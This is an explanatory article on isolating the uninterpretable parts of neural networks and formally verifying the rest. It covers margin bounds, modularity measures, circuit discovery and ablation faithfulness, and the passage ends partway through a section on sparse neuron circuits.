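# Isolating the hard-to-interpret parts of a neural network and verifying the rest

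## What does it mean to isolate the opaque part of a network and verify the rest?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the function's error on examples. Nobody designs the resulting computation, so researchers who want to know how a trained network arrives at its outputs have to work backwards from its weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes when it runs. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, has produced detailed accounts of some parts of some networks and very little about others.

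Isolating the opaque part of a network and verifying the rest is a proposed way to get guarantees about a network that is only partly understood. An analyst separates the components that have an accepted account of what they compute from those that don't. The analyst then proves that the explained components behave as described, and proves a limit on how much the unexplained ones can change the result. If that limit is small enough, a guarantee about the whole network follows.

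### Transformers, features and circuits

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in a way that makes them easier to analyze in parts. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A matrix converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for each possible next token.

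A layer has two halves. Attention heads move information between positions: each head computes how much one position should draw on each of the others and adds a transformed mixture of their vectors to the stream. The heads run in parallel and their outputs simply add up. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then treats each position separately, passing the vector through a wide row of neurons (typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions) that apply a nonlinear function. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the whole update in two lines, here with x for the stream as it enters the layer:

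x′ = x + Attn(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis because they had made so little progress in understanding them. Five years later, Ladner and Althoff still treat attention as readable and the MLP as hard to interpret.

The opaque part of a network is hard to isolate partly because single neurons rarely stand for single things. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to recognisable properties of the input, such as a language or a famous person. A network can hold more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced it deliberately by training a tiny network to squeeze five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network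 kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored extra features in overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference, but rare features are seldom active at the same time, and the nonlinear function at the output filters out small amounts of noise. A neuron in such a network responds to several unrelated features, and a feature spreads over several neurons, so every neuron in a layer may be partly explained and partly unexplained.

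To separate overlapping features, researchers train a stand-in, a simpler network that approximates part of the model. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at some point in the model from a few active features at a time. It computes D·φ(E·x + a) + b, where E maps the stream x to a much longer list of candidate features, φ switches most of them off, and D maps the active ones back. A transcoder has the same form but approximates an MLP's output from its input. Neither is exact, and the numerical difference between the model and its stand-in, called the remainder, is the part left unexplained. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a transcoder spanning the layers. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy ones. Adding the remainder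 back as "error nodes" restored exact agreement on any one prompt, but they note that matching outputs do not show that the two models use the same mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, describes error nodes as holding "everything else".

A circuit is a subgraph of a network's components that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour. They usually find it by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another input and seeing what changes. The same review gives three standard tests. A circuit should be faithful (it behaves much like the whole network on the task), minimal (it contains nothing superfluous) and complete (it leaves out nothing important). Completeness matters most here, because whatever a circuit omits still runs in the real network.

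Formal verification comes from a different tradition. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) states the problem for neural networks: given a network, a condition on its inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, determine whether any input that meets the condition produces an unsafe output. If none does, the property holds for every permitted input, including untested ones. To save computation, verifiers often enclose the possible outputs in a region larger than the true one. A proof that succeeds on the larger region is still valid, but a failed proof may mean either that the property is false or only that the region was too large.

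### The split and what it requires

A transformer's final vector r is a sum, so an analyst can write it as r = e + u, where e is the total contribution of the explained components and u is the total contribution of the unexplained ones. The logits are linear in r, so they also split into a part from e and a part from u.

The split is worth making only if the opacity is concentrated and the influence of the unexplained part has a provable limit. If every head and every MLP contains some computation that nobody can explain, and that computation can't be separated from the rest, then the explained part is nearly empty and a proof about it covers nothing of interest. Even a single unexplained neuron can overturn any decision the explained part makes if its output can grow without bound. How concentrated the opacity is has to be measured in trained networks. The provable limit on influence depends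 on both the network and how tight a bound current methods can prove.

*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example of why a good explanation does not supply the limit by itself. In one well-studied image network, a neuron that detects curves in an early layer feeds another curve detector in a later layer, and the weights between them look exactly as one would expect. An interpretability researcher would accept this as an account of how the later neuron works. Someone trying to prove that the later neuron fires when the early one does would also have to rule out an "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the signal, so the proof has to deal with all the other connections, including those unrelated to curves.

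### A worked margin

Suppose a model has to choose between two next tokens, and A is the right one. Each token has a readout vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with r. Let d be the difference between the readout vectors of A and B. The margin by which A leads is then

d·r = d·e + d·u

Suppose the explained part favours A by d·e = 3.0, and d has length 2. If the unexplained part adds a vector u of length at most 1.2, it can shift the margin by at most 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of d·u to the length of d times the length of u. A still leads by at least 0.6, so we can certify the decision without knowing what the unexplained part computes. This works only if the limit on u's length is below 1.5. With a limit of 1.6, the shift could reach 3.2 and the worst-case margin would be −0.2, so we could not certify the decision.

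With the limit at 1.6, the model may still choose A every time. The decision would reverse only if u were close to the maximum length and pointed within about 20 degrees of the direction opposite d. In a stream of 768 dimensions, the width of the small language model GPT-2, a vector of length 1.6 pointing in a random direction would typically move the margin by only about 0.1. But trained components do not point in random directions, and a proof has to allow for the bad direction until someone rules it out. Much of the dispute over this strategy is about whether the benefits of this caution outweigh its drawbacks.

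The arithmetic is simple partly because it leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the readout in real models. Elhage and colleagues set this step aside in their 2021 framework. Multiplying both logits by the same positive factor changes the gap between them but not which is larger. Any constant that the step adds afterwards needs its own term in the sum. The arithmetic also compares only two tokens, and every other token in the vocabulary needs a margin too.

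A more serious omission is that the unexplained part can change the 3.0. The explained and unexplained parts are separate only at the final sum. Earlier in the network, explained heads take their input from a stream that already contains the unexplained part's output, so u can change e. The *Open Problems* review likewise distinguishes a component's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later layers, and warns that reading contributions off the final vector captures only the direct effect. For the certificate to be sound, 3.0 has to be the smallest value that d·e can take, whatever the unexplained part passes to the explained part. A proof therefore has to cover the whole interface, which is the set of values that can pass between the two parts.

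### Four meanings of "verified"

Anyone who reports that the limit of 1.2 is "verified" could mean four quite different things.

They may have tested the limit by running the model on ten thousand prompts and finding that the unexplained part never added a vector longer than 1.2. This is evidence that the limit holds for similar prompts, but it is little evidence that it holds for a prompt built to break it.

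Researchers may have an explanation of the component that fits the experiments, perhaps that it makes a small correction after quotation marks. The *Open Problems* review says the field has too often treated such hypotheses as conclusions. It also cites work by Miller and colleagues in which circuits matched a model's average performance on a task but approximated it poorly on individual inputs, where a guarantee has to hold.

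Researchers may prove a claim about the opaque part on a declared domain, the exact set of inputs the claim covers. Ladner and Althoff do this for the gap between GPT-2 and its stand-in, a sparse autoencoder, by computing an upper limit on that gap. Their domain is a sentence and all variants that replace its words with synonyms. For the autoencoder at layer 1, they proved that, on average, no coordinate is off by more than 1. This result has two weaknesses here. First, verifiers cannot yet handle the full model, so Ladner and Althoff built the set of activations at each layer from sampled sentences, and the proof does not establish that every synonym variant falls inside that set. Second, a limit of 1 on each of 768 coordinates still allows an error vector of length 28, so a bound can be correct but too loose to protect a margin. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cautions more generally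 that a formal guarantee applies only under its own assumptions.

Or they may have proved it for all inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, so nobody can check them one by one. A proof has to use some structure in the network.

It is possible to have a proof about a network without an explanation of its behavior, or the reverse. *VeriX* (2022), a method for explaining the predictions of neural networks, starts from the observation that verifiers confirm or refute a property without showing why the network behaves as it does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, ranks verification from level 0 to level 10. Informal tests are at level 1 and automated searches for failures are at levels 4 and 5. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, and only level 10 requires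 a proof short enough for people to read and check. The proposal counts levels 8 and above as strong guarantees. In the margin example, both the 3.0 and the 1.2 need at least a proof on the same declared domain, because if either number comes from testing, the conclusion also depends on testing.

### Where the strategy comes from

The strategy seems to have no founding paper. It combines ideas from circuit research, neural network verification and safety engineering. Circuit research contributes the additive view of the transformer and the practice of assigning roles to components. Verification contributes proofs that cover sets of inputs. Researchers have begun to combine these two fields. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) searches for circuits with provable guarantees, so far in vision models. Safety engineering contributes the practice of proving a system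 safe piece by piece. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends splitting a system's proof into obligations on its components, with contracts at the interfaces, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists building systems from smaller verified components as a research direction.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to stating the split formally. It writes a model as F + r, where F predicts from concepts that a person understands and r supplies whatever F misses. Its isolation condition requires that r have no effect on F, either during training or when the model runs, so switching r off leaves exactly the interpretable model that training F alone would have produced. This removes the problem of u changing e, but it does not limit r's influence on the prediction. Because the aim is to lose no predictive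 power, r can be as large as accuracy requires and can override F on any input.

An older family of hybrid models divides the inputs instead of the network. In *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018), each case goes first to a simple, readable model, and a black box handles only the cases that model cannot decide. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) later gave a theory and taxonomy of these designs in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*. The black box has no influence on the cases the readable model accepts, so no bound is needed there, but the remaining cases have no guarantee. Inputs cannot be divided this cleanly in a language model whose MLPs take part in every prediction.

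## How is modularity measured, and how modular are trained networks?

An analyst can isolate the opaque part of a network only if the network divides into parts. Modularity is the degree to which a network divides this way. A modular network has groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) found no universally agreed definition beyond this general idea. Structural measures use only the network's weights, while functional measures use what groups of neurons do when the network runs. The same network can score high on one kind of measure and low on the other.

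### The normalised cut

Structural measures treat the network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and each weight is a link whose strength is the weight's absolute value. A neuron's degree is the total strength of its links. To score a division into groups X₁ to X_k, take the weight of the links that leave each group, W, divide it by the total degree of the neurons in the group, vol, and add up the results:

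n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k, rest)/vol(X_k)

This sum is the normalised cut, or n-cut, and a low value means a more modular network. Without the division by degree, the smallest cut would often just separate one weakly connected neuron from the rest.

For example, suppose four neurons form a chain in which links a–b and c–d have weight 5 and link b–c has weight 1. The natural groups are {a, b} and {c, d}. Only b–c crosses between them, so W is 1 for each group. Neurons a and b have degrees 5 and 6, so their group's total is 11, and the other group has the same total. The n-cut is 1/11 + 1/11 = 2/11, or about 0.18. If instead all six possible links existed with weight 1, every neuron would have degree 3, each group would have a total of 6, and four links would cross, so the n-cut would be 4/6 + 4/6, or about 1.33.

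Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of a group's connection weight that leaves the group. This share is 9% for the chain and 67% for the fully linked neurons.

A real network can be divided in too many ways to try them all, so researchers use spectral clustering, which finds a good division from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph. This method may miss the best division, so a network can be somewhat more modular than its reported n-cut suggests.

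### Clusterability in image classifiers

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) applied this measure to image classifiers, dividing each into 12 groups. It compared each trained network with untrained networks and with copies of itself that had the weights in each layer randomly shuffled. The shuffled copies were needed because a layer with a few large weights and many zeros is easier to divide into groups, whatever the network has learned.

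Their smaller networks were plain multi-layer perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. After training these networks, they pruned away 90% of the weights. The larger networks were existing classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The last column here is the n-cut divided by 12.

| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Weight leaving a group |
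|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, handwritten digits | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% |
| The same, trained with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% |
| The same, trained with an L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 84% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24% |

Untrained perceptrons had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, so training usually made them more modular. Each of the five networks trained without regularisation was more modular than all 50 of its shuffled copies, as was each of the five trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Each ImageNet classifier was more modular than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies.

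These differences are statistically clear, but most of them are small. In the ordinary perceptron, about three quarters of a typical group's connection weight still went to other groups. ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 look much more modular, but their shuffled copies do too, which means nearly all of their modularity comes from how their designers arranged the layers. The result also depended on the training method, since perceptrons trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, were far less modular than their shuffled copies. Small convolutional networks were usually no more modular than their shuffled copies.

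Learning seems to create the modular structure. When Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons on random images with random labels, the networks could not learn the labels and were no more modular than their shuffled copies. When the random dataset was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more modular than every shuffled copy.

Separating the explained part of a network from the unexplained part divides it in two, so their test with two groups instead of 12 is especially relevant. None of the 40 pruned perceptrons they tested this way was significantly more modular than its shuffled copies. The two-way n-cuts were low, at about 0.32, but those of the shuffled copies were equally low, presumably because any deep network can be cut between two layers. These results do not rule out a small, well-separated opaque part, since the n-cut favours groups of similar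 total degree.

They also tried to make networks more modular. One method added a training penalty based on the eigenvalues that spectral clustering uses. In a small pruned perceptron, this lowered the n-cut from 7.1 to 5.5, but test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Another method, which needed less computation, gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags before training, then strengthened the weights between neurons with the same tag and weakened the others. This lowered the pruned digit classifier's n-cut from 8.9 to 5.8 with almost no loss of accuracy, but the tags had much less effect in convolutional networks. Later work trains language models for modularity. *EMO* (2026), for example, makes all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of sub-networks.

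### Measuring what groups of neurons do

A group of neurons that is distinct in the network's weights may not have a distinct function. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) proposes two scores to test this. Importance is the drop in accuracy when the group is removed. Coherence is how consistently the group's neurons respond to the same features of the input. One test of coherence generates an image that activates the whole group as strongly as possible. If a single image can strongly activate all the neurons, they probably detect related features.

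Each group was compared with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. In VGG-16, removing a group found from the weights typically did about one and a half times as much damage as removing a random group. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, removing a typical group did only about half as much damage as removing a random one, although unusually many individual groups were very important. Groups were usually coherent on the image test but did not specialise in particular classes, such as dogs or trucks.

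Researchers can test for a sub-task more directly with learned weight masks. They freeze a trained network's weights, then train a mask that switches most of them off and keeps those that let the network perform one part of its task. If the masks for two sub-tasks keep different weights, the network handles the sub-tasks separately. According to Sun and Guyon, Csordás and colleagues used masks to find the weights solely responsible for individual classes in a trained classifier. However, training a mask can also find a working sub-network among random, untrained weights, so a successful mask may reveal a computation that the original network never used. Researchers therefore need to check that masks work much better on trained weights than on random ones.

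A third approach clusters neurons by similarity. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared two kinds of similarity measure in 249 small digit classifiers. Neurons are similar under upstream measures if they respond alike to changes in the input, and under downstream measures if changes in their activity affect the output alike. The two kinds of measure produced largely different clusters.

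Upstream groups show which neurons become active together, but a bound on an unexplained part's influence concerns the output. An analyst who relies on upstream groups may therefore draw the part's boundary in the wrong place.

Lange and colleagues also found that dropout raised modularity scores more than any other regularisation they tried, although they had expected it to lower them. Neurons in the same group had become near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could replace another when dropout switched it off. This may explain why dropout made the perceptrons in the table more modular. If so, part of their measured modularity is redundancy, which leaves an analyst fewer distinct computations to explain but does not separate those computations from each other.

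### Does separation produce specialisation?

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested the link between structure and function in a network they built from two sub-networks of 100 neurons each. Each sub-network saw its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether the digits were both odd or both even, or one of each. Each sub-network therefore needed only one bit of information from the other. Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the sub-networks from one to all 10,000 in each direction.

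They measured structure with a score called Q, the share of connections that fall inside groups minus the share expected if the connections were rearranged at random. For two groups of equal size, Q can't exceed 0.5. They measured specialisation in three ways: by using weight masks, by retraining a narrow output layer to see which digit a sub-network could identify, and by checking whether a sub-network's activity stayed the same when only the other digit changed.

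On the retraining and activity measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, which corresponds to fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. On the mask measure, it rose gradually, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, a network could have little or no specialisation on any of the three measures. The four-neuron chain above, which looks clearly divided, has a Q of 0.41.

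The later article *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) reached the same general conclusion with several variations of the architecture. Specialisation appeared only when the task's features were meaningfully separable, and more readily when the network had few resources. It also changed over time as information moved between the sub-networks. Even separable tasks do not always produce specialisation. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025), recurrent networks that had to remember two independent items mixed them unless training explicitly minimised the mutual information between two groups of neurons.

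These results show that an analyst can't infer specialised parts from a moderately good structural score. The networks are toys, so large models may still have specialised parts.

### Modules in language models

The n-cut is awkward to apply to a transformer because all the layers share the residual stream, so a neuron can affect any neuron in a later layer and few pairs are clearly unconnected. Recent studies of language models instead group components by their behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that attention heads are interchangeable at the start of training and develop distinct functions as it proceeds, which is a reason to expect some specialisation.

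Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) found the least modularity, in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*. They studied three models of the Llama 2 generation and treated whole weight matrices as modules, such as the one that computes an attention layer's queries. They had ChatGPT 3.5 label the skills required for each question in 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. They then pruned the model separately for each set, recorded which matrices kept the most weights, and grouped matrices that served the same skills.

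Each group of matrices had its own mix of skills. But grouping the skills by the matrices they shared produced clusters that matched standard categories such as memory and language about as well as chance (agreement scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). Fine-tuning only the matrices associated with a skill gave no clear gain over fine-tuning the same number of random ones. The study depends heavily on the skill labels, which came from a model that was already old. A whole matrix is also a coarse unit, so if two skills use different neurons in the same layer, this method will mostly count them as using the same module.

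*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies individual neurons in three Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Its algorithm jointly sorts neurons and text samples into matching groups, so that each group of neurons is highly active on its own samples and no group is very small. With 15 groups in the largest model, a simple classifier identified a sample's category from the groups' average activity with 82% accuracy, compared with 79% for groups from K-means, a standard clustering method.

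The word "decoupled" in the title is a stronger claim than the method can establish. The algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one group, so the groups can't overlap even if the model's real functions do. The main tests measure which neurons are active together, not what the model loses when a group is removed.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the difference between the answers and kept the top 0.1%. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for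 tasks in different domains.

They then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with values from the alternative prompt and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Language was the most separate domain. Disrupting its neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on tasks in other domains. The separation was weakest for physical reasoning (16.0 points within the domain and 4.1 outside it) and social reasoning (7.9 and 2.0), where the loss within the domain was only about four times the loss outside it.

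This conflicts less with the Llama 2 result than it seems to, because Han and colleagues found that the four domains used mostly the same middle and late layers but different neurons within them. That pattern would be hard to see if the units were whole matrices. A boundary between domains would therefore have to run through layers instead of between them.

The study can miss neurons that matter for verification, because a neuron that is equally active on both prompts in a pair gets a score of zero, however essential it is. The comparison therefore leaves out any neurons that all the tasks need but that do the same thing on both prompts. The low overlap shows that the task-specific neurons are separate, but not that the other 99.9% of neurons divide up in the same way. Even within a domain, most of the top neurons differed from task to task.

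In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for communities of neurons without choosing tasks in advance. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, recorded the five most influential MLP neurons in each layer for each prompt, and linked neurons that appeared together unusually often. An algorithm then picked out communities of up to 128 neurons. On new prompts, they tested whether removing a community substantially changed the prediction, and whether keeping it preserved the prediction when they removed almost all the other MLP neurons in the same layers.

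Shilov and colleagues found thousands of candidate communities, for functions such as grammatical agreement, closing parentheses, copying names from earlier in the text, and addition. But only 10.3% of new prompts had a community that passed the tests in at least one layer, 8.7% in at least four layers, and 3.3% in at least twelve. They suggest that some of the other prompts involve computations that need many neurons, and that their method misses some communities. Even a community that passes the tests explains only part of a prediction, because attention and all the other layers still run as normal.

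### A separate module can still be unreadable

Modularity shows where an analyst could draw a boundary, but not whether anyone can explain the part inside it. For example, Béna and Goodman's sub-networks are almost completely separate when they have one connection in each direction, and each specialises in its own digit. But each contains 100 densely connected neurons, and none of the three specialisation scores explains how it recognises a digit. Hod and colleagues make a similar point about their own scores, which can pick out groups worth studying but can't identify the sub-task a group performs.

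A computation that is easy to describe can also be spread across several layers, so that no single layer or block contains it. One of the communities in Llama-3.1-8B makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". It consists of six neurons in six different layers, out of 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers. Removing the six changed the predictions greatly, with a median KL divergence (a measure of how far the model's probabilities move, where 0 means no change) of 4.99. Keeping only those six, plus four neurons that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts, gave a median of 0.053. This example doesn't show whether most behaviours have such small circuits.

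A narrow boundary also doesn't guarantee a small influence. When Béna and Goodman's sub-networks have one connection in each direction, the n-cut between them is close to zero, but the one bit that each needs from the other determines which digit the network should report. An analyst who finds a well-separated opaque module still has to prove a limit on its influence.

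## Are behaviours carried by small circuits or by most of the network?

Isolating the unexplained part of a language model is easier if each behaviour depends on only a few components. Researchers have found evidence both for small circuits and for computation that uses most of the network. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they search for circuits and score them.

### How researchers find a circuit

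*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) described the workflow behind the early circuit studies and automated its slowest step. Researchers first choose a behaviour, prompts that produce it, and a metric. For example, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and the metric is the probability of the numbers above 17 minus the probability of the rest.

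Researchers then choose the units of analysis, such as attention heads and whole MLPs, and draw the model as a graph. An edge from one unit to a later one represents the earlier unit's contribution to the later one's input. They also choose which values to substitute when they ablate part of the model. In this example, the values come from similar sentences in which the first year ends in 01, so almost any ending is possible for the second year.

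The algorithm that Conmy and colleagues proposed, ACDC, then removes edges while the output stays close to the original:

1. Start at the output and work back towards the input, one unit at a time.
2. For each edge that enters the unit, replace the value it carries with the value from the altered prompt.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions move from those of the full model, using KL divergence.
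4. If removing the edge increases the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, leave it out permanently. Otherwise, put it back.

The edges that ACDC keeps form the circuit, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. On the dates task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. The algorithm tests each edge only once, and on one of the tasks the order of testing changed the result.

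### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model predates ACDC. It comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

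Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this signal to make the "name mover" heads attend less to "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing every other head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the original lead.

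The test left every MLP running. When Wang and colleagues removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuit relies on computation they did not explain.

Wang and colleagues also removed all the known name movers at once, to check whether they had missed any. The lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers called the eight most influential of these "backup name movers". Only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers before the removal, so an analyst who studied only the intact model could easily have overlooked the others. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing parts, but they did not test this.

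To look for other omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the two should still perform about equally well. This held when the set was random or was a whole class of heads. But when they searched for sets that made the circuit and the model differ most, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead.

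### Why redundancy makes a circuit look complete

A search can miss a backup. For example, suppose heads A and B can each supply the right name, and a later unit acts as an OR gate, responding fully if at least one of them does.

| Active heads | Lead of the right name |
|---|---|
| A and B | 3 |
| A only | 3 |
| B only | 3 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing head A or head B alone changes nothing. If an algorithm like ACDC tests A first, it discards A. Removing B then drops the lead to 0, so the algorithm keeps B. The resulting circuit, which contains only B, reproduces the behaviour perfectly and looks better than the true circuit because it is smaller. If the algorithm had tested B first, it would have kept only A. A method that scores each head separately in the intact model would give both a score of zero and could miss both.

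Head A, which the circuit discards, still runs in the full network. If a new prompt activates A but not B, the circuit predicts a lead of 0, but the model produces a lead of 3. A certificate that the model names Mary only when B is active would be false, even though the circuit matched the model on every test prompt.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compare OR gates with AND gates, where removing any one input disables the unit, and what they call ADDER gates, where each input contributes separately to the total. Standard ablation starts from the normal run and corrupts one value at a time, which reveals AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates.

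The reverse procedure starts from a run on the altered prompt and restores one normal value at a time. In the example, restoring either A or B alone raises the lead from 0 to 3, so the search finds both. It misses AND gates, because restoring only one of two necessary inputs has no effect.

Chen and colleagues therefore combined the two procedures. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing the combined circuits damaged performance more than removing standard circuits with the same number of edges, which suggests that the combined circuits omitted less. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the standard ones and varied less between random seeds. In the indirect-object task, the OR gates almost always joined components with the same function.

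The combined method still can't identify some kinds of interaction, such as a unit that responds when exactly one of its inputs is active. Testing every combination of removals would find every interaction, but a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million combinations.

### The score depends on the ablation

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on ablation choices that can seem minor. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the indirect-object circuit with different ablations. Scores were substantially higher when they ablated individual edges instead of whole heads. Scores were lower when the replacement values came from a single altered prompt instead of an average, and lower still when the ablation covered every token position. The version closest to the original hypothesis gave a median score well above 100%, meaning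 the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

The score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing the circuit's lead by the full model's. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 1. Dividing the average leads gives a score of 98%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real circuit, along with wide variation between prompts, including a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

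Some of these differences arise because each ablation tests a different task. Miller and colleagues show this in a tiny transformer that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". Its builders compiled it from a program, so the correct circuit is known. One edge carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Setting that edge to zero destroys the position information, so the circuit has to include the edge. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so the circuit can leave it out.

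Zero ablation of GPT-2 tests for everything the model needs to produce the right name, including what makes it produce a name at all. Mean ablation keeps whatever the test sentences have in common, so it tests only for what the model needs to choose between names. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports an extreme case of this difference in pretrained language models, where zero ablation and resampling from other inputs led to completely opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

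A certificate requires a limit on what the rest of the real network can output across all permitted inputs, and none of these ablations gives one.

### How many edges does a prediction need?

Most circuit studies test a narrow task. *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, January 2026) instead measured how much of a model is needed to predict ordinary text. It tested 13 models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text, averaging 20 words.

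Their graph has an edge for each contribution that an attention head moves from one token position to another, and edges for the MLPs and the residual stream. They ranked the edges by the size of the vectors on them. Working back from the output, they kept the edges above a threshold and set the others to zero. They used total variation distance to compare the pruned model's probabilities for every possible next token with the full model's. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so it is 0 if they match and 1 if they have no overlap.

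Repeating this at 15 thresholds gives a curve of error against size. Computation density, ρ, is the area under the curve:

ρ = ∫₀¹ ε(s) ds

Here s is the share of edges kept and ε(s) is the error with that share. If the error fell to zero once 1% of the edges were kept, ρ would be at most 0.01. If it fell in a straight line from 1 to 0, ρ would be 0.5.

The error fell roughly linearly in all the models, and typical densities were near the middle of the scale. In OLMo2-7B, a subgraph with about 30% of the edges recovered the most likely next token but little of the rest of the distribution. Kervadec and colleagues concluded that language models generally compute densely, contrary to the assumption behind much circuit research.

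Density also varied with the input. In OLMo2-7B, one fragment about music had a density of 0.5, and one about the history of mathematics in social analysis had a density of 0.8. Fragments that were dense for one model tended to be dense for others, with an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of models. Predicting rare words took more computation. Density was also higher when the model was less certain, but this relationship was weak.

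### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

That same month, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported much smaller circuits in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They tested whether Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuit and 40 to test it. The sentences in each pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They measured the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

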